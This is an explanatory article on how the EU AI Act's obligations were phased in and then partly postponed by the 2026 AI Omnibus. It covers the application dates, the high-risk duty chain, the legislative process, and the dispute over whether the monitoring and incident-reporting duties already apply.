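# The order of obligations when AI regulation is phased in or postponed

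## What does it mean to phase in or postpone an AI law?

An AI law places duties on the organisations that build, sell and use artificial intelligence, and legislators rarely make all of those duties binding on the same day. They phase in a law when its original text gives its parts different starting dates, and they postpone it when a later amendment delays one of those dates. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, is the main example of both. Its rules were to start in four steps between February 2025 and August 2027. In July 2026 an amendment known as the AI Omnibus moved the strictest of them to December 2027 and August 2028.

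The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a handful of practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and sets demanding rules for "high-risk" systems. It sets lighter transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes, and a separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build products on. The Act places no duties on other AI systems. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives an estimate from the drafting stage that these would make up 85 per cent of all AI systems.

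### Four dates

People use the phrase "comes into force" for several events. Even the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists most of the rules as coming into force on 2 August 2026, two years after the Act itself entered into force.

Entry into force is the day a published text becomes law, which for the AI Act was 1 August 2024. The institutions could then start work under the Act, but companies did not yet have any duties to perform. Each duty binds only from its application date, which can be months or years later. The European Union's *Joint Practical Guide*, a manual for the officials who draft EU legislation, gives two reasons for this gap. It lets the institutions set up new bodies and consult them on detailed rules, and it gives the people who must comply time to do so.

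Penalties can start later still. The Act's bans bound companies from 2 February 2025, but its chapter on penalties applied only from 2 August 2025, and the Commission dates the start of enforcement to 2 August 2026. The legislators left this gap deliberately. In Recital 179, one of the numbered reasons that precede the articles, they wrote that the bans' early start would affect other procedures, "such as in civil law". For instance, a person harmed by a banned system could rely on the ban when suing for damages, even if no regulator was ready to impose a fine.

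The fourth date is the end of any transition for systems already on the market. Legislators can give these systems a later deadline or exempt them from the new duties, and the AI Act does both. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. Most other high-risk systems on sale before the duties begin are exempt unless someone significantly redesigns them.

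The rules for general-purpose models have all four dates, each a year apart. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the duties of companies that release such models applied from 2 August 2025. The European Commission, in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, describes the next twelve months as a period in which developers of the most advanced models had to comply but it could not yet enforce the rules. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Saying that the rules for these models "started in 2025" is therefore correct only for the date the duties began to apply.

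### Who owes the duties, and for which systems

Most of the high-risk duties fall on the provider. A provider is a company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its professional work. For example, a software firm that sells a program for sorting job applications is a provider, and an employer who uses the program is a deployer. A deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies one, takes over the provider's duties.

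A system can become high-risk in two ways, one of which is through its use. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, access to essential services and law enforcement, and names particular uses within each, such as scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but a listed system that profiles individuals is always high-risk.

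The other way a system can be high-risk is through product safety law. This applies if the system is a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that law also requires an outside body to check the product before sale. The list covers toys, lifts and medical devices, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the formal name of the AI Omnibus, has since narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, which excludes features that only add convenience.

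### The chain from requirements to correction

For high-risk systems, the AI Act follows the method the EU already uses for ordinary products. The legislator sets broad requirements, standards bodies fill in the technical detail, and the manufacturer checks its product before selling it and stays responsible for it afterwards. Each stage uses what an earlier stage produced, so the order in which the stages start matters.

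The requirements come first. A provider must manage risks, govern the quality of its training data, document the system, build in automatic logging, inform deployers, make human oversight possible and secure the system against attack. These requirements are worded broadly. For example, data sets must be "sufficiently representative", and the risk that remains after precautions must be one the provider can judge acceptable. An engineer cannot test a system against these requirements until someone decides which measurements and values satisfy them.

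Harmonised standards are meant to settle how providers can meet the law's requirements. They are technical documents that a European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the two European standardisation committees, for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. Once the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, publishes a reference to a standard, authorities presume that a system following it meets the requirements the standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. Providers may use other methods, but must then show that these suffice. The German occupational safety body KAN warns in *Presumption of conformity* that a reference in the Official Journal does not guarantee that the standard covers every necessary aspect.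 If the standards bodies fail to deliver, the Commission can write "common specifications", which carry the same presumption.

The provider then designs the system, tests it against metrics and thresholds it set in advance, and records this in technical documentation. It also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for matters such as testing, data handling and incident reporting. The technical documentation must include the post-market monitoring plan, so the provider has to decide before the first sale how it will monitor the system.

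In pre-market assessment, which EU law calls conformity assessment, the provider demonstrates that the system meets the requirements. The assessment is based on the documentation and, where standards exist, on whether the system meets them. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, the provider carries out the assessment itself, with no outside check. For the eighth, biometrics, it may do so only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has assessed and designated to test and certify products. AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the product law that covers them. Some of those laws let a manufacturer skip the outside check if it has applied all the relevant standards. Under the AI Act, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it has also applied the AI standards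 or common specifications.

When standards are missing, more providers need a notified body. If notified bodies are missing too, some providers have no ordinary way to enter the market lawfully. A provider that assesses itself can still go ahead without a standard, but with less certainty that an authority will later accept its interpretation of the requirements.

After a system passes its assessment, the provider signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE marking (the "CE" letters found on electrical goods and toys) and, for most Annex III systems, enters the system in an EU database. The provider can then sell the system. Importers must verify that the provider carried out the assessment, and distributors must check for the marking, so each later seller relies on the provider's work.

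Post-market monitoring begins once a system is in use. The provider collects and analyses data on the system's performance over its lifetime to judge whether it still meets the requirements used in the pre-market assessment. Much of the data has to come from deployers, who must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operates and keep its logs for at least six months. The provider uses what it learns in its risk management.

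A serious incident is a death, serious injury, major disruption or breach of fundamental rights linked to an AI system. The provider must report it to the authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within ten days if someone has died and two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Reporting depends less on the earlier obligations than monitoring does, because the provider only needs to have established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Nobody first has to find that the system breaks a requirement.

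The last obligation in the sequence is correction. A provider with reason to believe that its system does not comply must immediately repair, withdraw, disable or recall it, and must inform deployers and distributors. If a repair is a substantial modification, meaning a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose, the system must go through pre-market assessment again.

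### The timetable of 2024

The legislators staggered the Act by subject, not by step in this chain of duties. Within each of the two high-risk groups, a provider's duties were to begin together, from meeting the requirements to reporting incidents.

| Application date in the 2024 text | What began or was to begin |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, duty to train staff in the use of AI ("AI literacy"), bans |
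| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, rules on notified bodies, EU and national governance, penalties (except fines on providers of general-purpose models) |
| 2 August 2026 | The remaining rules, including those for Annex III high-risk systems, transparency duties and enforcement |
| 2 August 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) |

The legislators explained the order in Recital 179. They put the bans first because they considered the risks unacceptable. They put the rules for general-purpose models early because the technology and its adoption were moving fast. They scheduled the rules on governance and notified bodies to start a year before the main high-risk duties because they thought this infrastructure had to be working by the time companies needed it. They did not explain in the recital why AI in regulated products got a further year.

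Another recital encourages providers of high-risk systems to comply voluntarily during the transition. The Commission had to publish guidance on incident reporting within 12 months of entry into force and, within 18 months, guidelines on which systems count as high-risk and a template for the monitoring plan. A provider of an Annex III system would thus have had about half a year between the last of these documents and the start of its duties.

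The Act's timetable set no date for the standards. The Commission set their deadline in a separate request to CEN and CENELEC, initially 30 April 2025, about 15 months before the Annex III rules were due to apply. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, considered it crucial that the standards appear before the high-risk duties take effect, according to *AI Act implementation timeline* (Marcelin and Killmayer, 2025), a briefing for members of the European Parliament. The plan thus depended on standards whose delivery neither companies nor regulators controlled.

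### Staggering and postponement

A phased-in law sets its staggered dates when it is adopted, so companies and authorities know them from the day of publication and can prepare for each in turn. A postponement changes a date for which some of them have already hired staff, bought advice or redesigned products, and in the EU it requires a new legislative act. The AI Omnibus, which postponed the Annex III rules, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those rules would have begun to apply. This makes it a "stop-the-clock" amendment, since the postponed duties had not yet bound anyone. The same act also phased in a new ban, applicable from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

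Phasing in and postponing also have different reasons. Legislators stagger obligations based on a forecast of how long preparation will take, and a postponement usually means that the forecast was wrong. The AI Omnibus cites delays in standards and in national arrangements for governance and pre-market assessment, all of which were supposed to be in place before the duties applied under the 2024 timetable. EU drafting practice leaves little room for tying the start date to readiness instead. Under the *Joint Practical Guide*, drafters must give an application date as a day, month and year, and must avoid wording that makes a rule apply once the Commission has ascertained that some condition holds. The duties therefore apply on the fixed date even if the standards and notified bodies are not ready, unless legislators amend the law again.

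## How and why did the EU postpone its high-risk rules?

The European Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025, eight and a half months before the rules for Annex III systems were due to apply. The proposal was part of a wider campaign to cut the cost of EU law. The Commission wants to reduce administrative burdens by 25 per cent for all businesses, and by 35 per cent for small and medium-sized ones, by 2030. To reach that goal, the Commission put forward ten "omnibus" packages in 2025, each amending several existing laws at once, according to *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), a paper from the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank.

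During 2025 the Commission also asked businesses and others what was wrong with the EU's digital rules. Three public consultations in the spring received 718 responses, a call for evidence in the autumn received another 513, and a panel of smaller companies received 106. In its proposal, COM(2025) 836, the Commission concluded that member states had been slow to designate authorities and assessment bodies, and that companies still lacked standards, guidance and other tools for complying with the high-risk rules. It warned that these delays could make compliance much more expensive and slow innovation.

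The proposal changed more than dates. The 2024 Act required companies to make sure their staff knew enough about AI, and the Commission wanted to replace this with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage training. It also wanted to stop requiring providers to register Annex III systems that they had concluded were not high-risk. Other proposed changes would give more supervisory work to the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees general-purpose models, and allow more companies to process sensitive personal data to detect bias. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had to agree on all of this in time for the postponement to take effect.

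### The trigger the Commission proposed

The Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until companies had the means to comply, with a limit on how long the delay could last.

Under the draft, the Commission would first judge whether "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available, such as harmonised standards, common specifications and Commission guidelines. The rules would apply to Annex III systems six months after the Commission adopted a decision confirming that they were, and to Annex I systems twelve months after it. With or without a decision, the rules would apply to Annex III systems no later than 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems no later than 2 August 2028.

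| If the Commission had decided on | Annex III rules would apply from | Annex I rules would apply from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
| 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
| 1 July 2027 | 2 December 2027 (final date) | 1 July 2028 |
| 1 October 2027, or never | 2 December 2027 (final date) | 2 August 2028 (final date) |

The Commission could therefore bring forward the Annex III rules only by a decision made before 2 June 2027, and the Annex I rules only by one made before 2 August 2027. The AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, so the Annex III rules could have started in late January 2027 at the earliest.

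The trigger would have written into law the usual order of EU product regulation, in which standards come before the duties that depend on them. It would have protected that order only until the final dates, when the rules would have applied even if no standard existed. The draft did not define "adequate", so the Commission could have waited for a full set of standards or accepted its own guidelines as enough, without the agreement of any other institution. The *Joint Practical Guide* tells drafters to avoid this kind of condition.

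Even companies that wanted a delay disliked the uncertainty. In its position paper *AI omnibus* (16 February 2026), DIGITALEUROPE, the trade association for Europe's digital industry, called the link to standards sound in concept but objected that key dates would depend on a Commission assessment. It said companies typically need at least 12 months after the formal citation of a standard to build it into their products and procedures. The Commission had offered providers of Annex III systems six months' notice.

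Parliament's committees came to a similar view on 18 March, when they voted 101 to 9, with 8 abstentions, for a report that called for fixed dates and rejected the trigger as a source of unacceptable uncertainty, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* (2026). Under the trigger, a provider of recruitment software planning to launch a product in October 2027 might not have learned until April of that year whether the product needed a pre-market assessment before the launch. With fixed dates, the provider knows from the start that the duties begin in December.

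Parliament and the Council made the Commission's two final dates the only dates. This gave companies certainty, but it was also the longest delay the Commission had proposed. If standards had been ready by the end of 2026, the trigger could have started the Annex III rules in mid-2027, but under the fixed date they start in December. Standards could also arrive late, and one cited in mid-2027 would leave providers of Annex III systems only about six months to use it before the rules apply.

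All that remains of the trigger is Recital 40 of the final act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which states that the Commission "should ensure" that support measures are in place in due time. The recital is not binding, and the dates stay the same if the Commission fails to do so.

### Eight months from proposal to law

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 13 March 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. Parliament followed on 26 March, and the two began talks with the Commission the same day. They had planned their last meeting for 28 April but did not reach a provisional deal until 7 May, after nine hours of negotiations (Reuters, *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules*, 2026). The member states' ambassadors confirmed it on 13 May.

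Such a deal has no legal force until both institutions adopt it. Parliament did so on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. Their presidents signed the act on 8 July, the Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline of 2 August.

The legislators needed a special clause to postpone the high-risk rules before they began to apply. An EU regulation enters into force on the twentieth day after publication unless it specifies another date. That day would have been 13 August, and the high-risk rules would have applied for eleven days before being postponed. The legislators instead set entry into force on the third day after publication, "as a matter of urgency".

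The AI Omnibus took eight months, which was very fast by EU standards. DIGITALEUROPE puts the average time for passing a law during the 2019–2024 Parliament at around 20 months, and the AI Act took 39 months from proposal to publication.

### Old and new dates

| Subject | Date in the 2024 Act | Date after the AI Omnibus | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules, Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months later |
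| High-risk rules, Annex I systems | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months later |
| Marking of synthetic content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months later |
| At least one regulatory sandbox in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 12 months later |
| Ban on AI systems for non-consensual intimate material | None | 2 December 2026 | New |
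| Ban on AI systems for child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 | New |

The EU postponed the rules for the two groups of high-risk systems by different amounts, so the gap between their start dates shrank from a year to eight months.

The marking duty requires providers of generative AI to make their output detectable as artificial, in a form that machines can read. It has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, as planned, and only older systems got extra time. The Commission had proposed giving these six months, until February 2027, but the legislators cut this to four. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a press release on the final vote, gives the extension as three months, but both the dates and Recital 38 show that it is four.

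A regulatory sandbox is a supervised environment in which companies can develop and test AI before they sell it. Parliament and the Council added a delay to the national sandboxes, which the Commission had not proposed. The new deadline is 2 August 2027 in the Official Journal, but the Council's online timeline lists it as 2 December 2027.

The AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules but added two bans, which applied only four months after it entered into force. Neither ban was in the Commission's proposal. Parliament added a ban on "nudification" systems, which undress people in photographs, to its March position, according to The Next Web's *Europe is dismantling its own rulebook to compete with America* (2026). Since 2 December 2026, companies may not sell systems intended to produce such images of identifiable people without their consent, or to produce child sexual abuse material. They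 also may not sell other systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards against it. Deployers may not use any system to produce such material.

### The reasons the legislators gave

In Recital 2, the legislators wrote that delays in standards and national arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected. In Recital 40, they added that these delays threatened the effective start of the high-risk duties and could raise costs so much that keeping the original date would not be justified.

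The standards were well behind schedule, and several were not expected before late 2026 or 2027. Hanane Taidi, who heads the TIC Council, an association of testing and certification companies, said in Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) that many member states had also missed the August 2025 deadline for designating their authorities. Until they did so, no assessment body could become a notified body.

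These delays did not affect all high-risk systems equally. They could keep a biometric system off the market, whereas providers in the other seven areas of Annex III assess their own systems and could have gone ahead with less legal certainty. DIGITALEUROPE argues, however, that companies cannot realistically comply without standards, guidance and working authorities. The legislators postponed the rules by 16 months for all Annex III systems. They could have postponed them only for systems that need an outside assessment, but gave no reason in the recitals for not doing so.

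Parliament and the Council did not always consider standards indispensable. In the new bans, where they thought the harm was urgent, they were willing to let companies and courts work out the meaning of a broad phrase. Providers must now have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against the banned material, and Recital 12 ties adequacy to the state of the art, with no standard to define it. However, a ban on one kind of output is much less demanding for a company than the full set of high-risk requirements.

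Some critics doubt that missing standards were the real reason for the delay. *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation* (2026), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), attributes the package to pressure from the United States and American technology companies. Industry did ask for the delay, and the Jacques Delors Centre reports that some companies wanted an even longer one. But lobbying and missing standards would both have pushed legislators towards a postponement, so the outcome alone cannot show which mattered more. The Next Web criticises the package as a whole but calls it defensible to extend deadlines when the standards have not appeared.

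### Should the delay have come on its own?

DIGITALEUROPE supported the postponement but objected to the Commission putting it in the same act as other amendments. It argued that this would force Parliament and the Council to choose speed over quality, because a long debate could mean losing the delay. The association asked them to request a separate proposal that would only move the dates and to adopt it under an accelerated procedure, so that they could take their time over the rest of the reform.

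Parliament and the Council kept the package together, and only part of what DIGITALEUROPE feared happened. They found time to rewrite much of the proposal. They restored the registration duty in a simpler form and kept a weaker version of the duty to support staff training. They also restored the condition that companies may process sensitive data to detect bias only where strictly necessary.

DIGITALEUROPE got the fixed dates it had asked for, but little of its wider programme. It wanted the AI requirements for every regulated product to be built into the law for that product's sector, and the legislators agreed to this only for machinery. It also wanted an end to the registration duty and a 12-month grace period for all the transparency duties, and got neither. More time might have produced a more thorough reform, but not necessarily the one that industry wanted.

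Civil-society groups objected to the speed itself. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the European digital rights network EDRi, objects even to how the legislators added the two bans. It accepts that the harms the bans target are real but says the legislators bypassed the AI Act's existing procedure, in Article 112, for updating its list of prohibited practices. It also warns that the AI Omnibus will encourage lobbying for further changes to the EU's digital laws.

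### The missing impact assessment

Before proposing a major law, the Commission normally compares several options and estimates the effects of each. For the AI Omnibus, it produced only a staff working document estimating the savings. It explained that the amendments were technical and that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared".

The Jacques Delors Centre disputes this. It points out that the Commission could at least have compared its proposal with the existing timetable and asked how a delay would affect the people whom the high-risk rules protect. The Centre says the working document instead considered only savings and dismissed other effects as minimal. The document left out, for instance, companies that had already paid to prepare for August 2026 and might have to pay again.

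The negotiations support the Centre's view that there were other options. Within months, Parliament and the Council had replaced the trigger with fixed dates, a different policy with different effects. They could also have limited the delay to certain systems or chosen a shorter one. It is less clear that a full assessment was still possible. The Commission made its proposal in November with a deadline the following August, and the Centre conceded in its paper of 30 March 2026 that it was by then too late to assess the AI Omnibus properly. The Commission could have started earlier, though, since the standards had already missed their first deadline in April 2025.

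The Centre also sees a legal risk. EU law must be proportionate, meaning it must not go beyond what its aim requires, and the Court of Justice expects legislators to have enough information to judge this even when they have no formal impact assessment. If a measure reduces the protection of fundamental rights, the Centre thinks legislators would probably have to show that gentler options were not feasible. It adds that the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, made a preliminary finding of maladministration in how the Commission prepared an earlier omnibus on sustainability rules.

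The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, issued Joint Opinion 1/2026 on 20 January. According to the Jacques Delors Centre, they were concerned that later dates could affect the protection of fundamental rights. They also wanted strict limits on the use of sensitive data and recommended keeping the company duties that the Commission planned to remove. The legislators moved towards their position on sensitive data and company duties, but not on the dates.

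In its proposal, the Commission said it did not expect the AI Act's effect on fundamental rights to change, because the amendments altered neither the range of systems covered nor the requirements for them. That reasoning applies to the rules once they take effect, but not to the 16 months in which someone denied a job or a loan by an Annex III system cannot rely on the postponed duties. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) reports that critics are also concerned that some systems sold in the meantime could stay outside the rules permanently.

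## Which duties apply during the postponement?

Companies that sell or use high-risk AI systems already have duties under the AI Act, although the main high-risk rules start in December 2027 at the earliest. They must follow the Act's bans and transparency rules and support the AI training of their staff. These duties are undisputed, but people disagree over whether the rules on post-market monitoring and the reporting of serious incidents also apply yet. The legislators postponed three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems. The articles on monitoring and reporting are in a different chapter, whose start date did not change.

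Taken literally, the amended Act has therefore required providers to monitor high-risk systems and report incidents since 2 August 2026, but no one has to assess such a system before selling it until 16 months after that date. Few regulators or law firms describe the law this way, and the arguments against this reading are good but not conclusive.

### What Article 113 postpones

Under Article 113 of the AI Act, every provision applies from 2 August 2026 unless the article lists it as an exception. Holistic AI, a compliance company, publishes a consolidated copy of the current text on its website as *Article 113*.

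In the 2024 text, the exception for high-risk systems covered "Article 6(1) and the corresponding obligations in this Regulation", which were to apply from 2 August 2027. Article 6(1) classifies AI in regulated products as high-risk, and the "corresponding obligations" were all those that followed from that classification, in any chapter. In October 2025 the European Commission (2025) could therefore simply tell companies that the obligations for AI embedded in regulated products would start in August 2027. Annex III systems needed no exception because their rules started on the general date.

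In the AI Omnibus, the European Union replaced this exception with a list of sections and removed the words "corresponding obligations". Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III now apply from December 2027 for Annex III systems and from August 2028 for Annex I systems.

| Part of the AI Act | Subject | Application date |
|---|---|---|
| Chapters I and II | Definitions, staff training, bans | 2 February 2025 (two new bans: 2 December 2026) |
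| Chapter III, Section 1 (Articles 6–7) | Which systems are high-risk | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Chapter III, Section 2 (Articles 8–15) | Requirements for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Chapter III, Section 3 (Articles 16–27) | Duties of providers, deployers and sellers | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Chapter III, Section 4 (Articles 28–39) | Notified bodies | 2 August 2025 |
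| Chapter III, Section 5 (Articles 40–49) | Standards, pre-market assessment, CE marking, registration | 2 August 2026 |
| Chapter IV (Article 50) | Transparency | 2 August 2026 |
| Chapter IX (Articles 72–94) | Monitoring, incident reports, market surveillance, complaints | 2 August 2026 |

The change seems to have brought two duties forward by a year for AI in regulated products such as toys, lifts and medical devices, although the act that made it was meant to give companies more time. Providers had to start monitoring these systems in August 2027 under the old wording, but in August 2026 under the new wording, two years before the systems have to meet any requirements. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, records the change in exactly these terms.

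Machinery is the exception because the legislators moved it to a part of Annex I to which only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly. Those articles do not include the ones on monitoring and reporting.

The limit to three sections was deliberate. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission's proposal of November 2025 already contained it. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) shows that governments also examined the list of postponed provisions during the negotiations. Denmark noticed that the draft would also postpone the Commission's duty under Article 6(5) to publish guidelines on which systems are high-risk. The final text exempts that duty from the postponement. Italy asked to postpone Chapter VI, on regulatory sandboxes and other support for innovation, along with the three sections. The legislators did not, though they gave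 the sandboxes a later deadline elsewhere in the Act.

### What Articles 72 and 73 require

The monitoring duty in Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data, document its monitoring system, and keep that system in proportion to the technology and its risks. Where relevant, the provider must also study how the product interacts with other AI systems. It does all this under the written monitoring plan.

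The legislators kept the monitoring plan in the AI Omnibus but dropped the binding template that the Commission was to adopt for it. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template, which the legislators say in Recital 41 will let providers fit monitoring to their own organisation. Manufacturers that already monitor their products under another EU product law may build the AI elements into their existing system.

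Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. This national authority checks products and AI systems already on the market. The provider must report as soon as it has established a likely causal link between the AI system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. That limit falls to ten days for a death and two days for disrupted critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

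A provider that lacks some of the facts can send an incomplete report and add to it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It may not alter the system in a way that could hamper a later inquiry into the causes until it has informed the authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the first aim of reporting as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), a law firm's summary of the draft, lists accountability, quick correction and public trust as the other aims.

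Under the AI Act, providers need to report only breaches of fundamental rights if another EU law already requires them to send equivalent reports or if their system is a medical device. An early start to reporting would therefore change little for a maker of AI-based diagnostic equipment and more for a maker of AI-controlled lifts.

The AI Omnibus adds a paragraph under which providers of systems that the AI Office supervises report serious incidents to that office, which passes the information to the national authority. These systems include those built on a general-purpose model from the same company, with some exceptions, and those that form part of a very large online platform. The paragraph has no start date of its own, so the general date applies to it as well.

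### How the two duties depend on postponed rules

Monitoring is hard to separate from the postponed sections. Under Article 72, it is meant to let the provider judge whether a system still complies with the requirements in Section 2, but no system has to comply with them until December 2027. The monitoring plan is also part of the technical documentation required by Article 11, which is in Section 2 too, so providers do not yet have to draw up that documentation.

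The legislators also postponed the duties that would supply the data, because Articles 17 and 26 both belong to Section 3. Article 17 requires a provider's quality management system to include procedures for monitoring and for reporting incidents. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system, keep its logs and tell the provider about serious incidents. A provider could still collect data through its own contracts and customer support, but it could not rely on the AI Act to make its customers help.

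Incident reporting depends less on other obligations. A provider can recognise a death or a discriminatory decision without a standard, a plan or a completed assessment. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the whole Act, shows that the definition of "serious incident" in Article 3, which has applied since February 2025, covers incidents involving any AI system. Article 73 limits the reporting duty to high-risk systems, but Article 3 does not define "high-risk". Only Article 6, which is in Section 1, determines which systems are high-risk.

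### The literal reading

On the literal reading, the duties in Articles 72 and 73 have bound providers since August 2026, because Article 113 names the postponed provisions and these two are not among them. The legislators singled out one paragraph, Article 6(5), which shows that they could be precise when they wanted to. Recital 40, which explains the postponement, likewise refers only to the obligations in Sections 1, 2 and 3.

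The reasons for the postponement also apply poorly to incident reporting. The legislators cited late standards and a slow start for national authorities and assessment bodies. A company does not need a standard or an assessment body to tell an authority that its system has injured someone. Early reports could also give authorities evidence about systems already in use before the other high-risk requirements start.

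Some law firms describe the postponement in ways that support this reading without quite adopting it. White & Case writes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the postponement covers only Chapter III and that other obligations for high-risk systems keep their dates, but the example it gives is transparency. Steptoe also says that the AI Omnibus did not change the dates of any other duties. It adds that providers "remain required" to have a monitoring system and plan, but does not say when that requirement starts to apply.

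The literal reading is hard to accept because it would make providers of high-risk AI assess their systems against requirements that do not yet apply. Section 5 of Chapter III also kept the general date, and it contains Article 43, on pre-market assessment, and Article 49, on registration in the EU database. If every provision outside the three postponed sections already binds these providers, they have had to follow the assessment procedure and register since August 2026.

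A defender of the literal reading could answer that the duty to put a system through assessment before sale comes from Article 16, in Section 3, and that Article 43 only sets out the procedure. That answer works for assessment but less well for registration, because Article 49 itself requires registration before sale, just as Articles 72 and 73 impose their own duties.

The legislators also had reasons to leave Section 5 and Chapter IX in place that were unrelated to imposing these duties early. Section 5 contains the rules on harmonised standards, and these rules have to work before companies can use the standards. It also lets notified bodies that already certify products under other EU laws assess high-risk AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026 while they apply for designation under the AI Act. Delaying Section 5 until August 2028 for regulated products would have defeated that arrangement.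 Chapter IX contains the investigative powers that authorities need now to enforce the bans and transparency rules. To postpone the monitoring and reporting duties, the legislators would have had to name Articles 72 and 73 separately. They may have overlooked these articles or thought it unnecessary to name them.

### Duties without any system to apply to

On one view, the duties in Articles 72 and 73 cannot bind anyone until Article 6 applies. Both articles concern providers of high-risk AI systems, and a system counts as high-risk only under Article 6, which does not apply before December 2027. So although Articles 72 and 73 have applied since August 2026, no system falls under them yet. They will start to bind automatically as Article 6 begins to apply, first to Annex III systems and then to Annex I systems.

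This reading is attractive because it fits the wording of Article 113 and avoids the strange results. It explains why providers need not register or assess their systems yet, and it lets standards bodies, notified bodies and authorities prepare.

The AI Omnibus itself contains the best argument that a system can count as high-risk before December 2027. The new Article 4a permits providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. The legislators explain in Recital 9 that this permission should apply already, so that providers can prepare for the high-risk requirements. It would be useless to them if no system counted as high-risk yet. The same problem would arise with Chapter VI, which has applied since August 2026 and allows real-world tests of "high-risk AI systems listed in Annex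 III". The legislators evidently thought that people could identify a high-risk system before Article 6 took effect.

One could distinguish permissions from duties. A company preparing for a future rule can reasonably use a permission based on how the law will classify its system, but a duty that exposes the company to penalties needs a firmer basis than that. This distinction is a sensible inference, though the Act contains no such rule.

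In 2024, the legislators postponed Article 6(1) "and the corresponding obligations". They would not have needed the extra words if postponing the classification rule had been enough to suspend every duty that depends on it. They may have added the words only for clarity, but then it is hard to see why they would have removed them in an amendment meant to increase legal certainty.

### A common start

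The legislators may instead have intended monitoring and reporting to start with the other high-risk rules but drafted the exception too narrowly. Several parts of the AI Omnibus support this reading.

The deadline for the monitoring guidance suggests that the duty in Article 72 does not begin on the general date. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish the guidance, which is 13 months after the general date and three months before the rules for Annex III systems begin. According to Recital 41, the guidance is meant to clarify how providers must comply with Article 72. It would be strange to schedule that guidance for more than a year after the duty began. In the 2024 timetable, the template was due six months before the duty began.

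The rules for machinery are stronger evidence because they mention Articles 72 and 73 by number. The Commission must add requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation that reflect Section 2 of Chapter III and Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73 of the AI Act, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. In Recital 42, the legislators explain that this date avoids a legal gap and matches the start of "the relevant high-risk AI system rules". If monitoring and reporting had already begun for other products in August 2026, that date would leave machinery with a two-year gap. The explanation therefore makes sense only if the legislators believed that Articles 72 and 73 would start for regulated products in August 2028.

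The recitals also give no reason for bringing the duties forward for regulated products, though legislators would normally explain a decision to tighten the law by a year in an act meant to simplify it. Recital 40 instead describes the later date for these products as giving companies time to adapt. For Annex III systems, the exemption for systems already on the market supports the same reading, because it covers "this Regulation" as a whole, not only Chapter III, for most systems sold before the new date.

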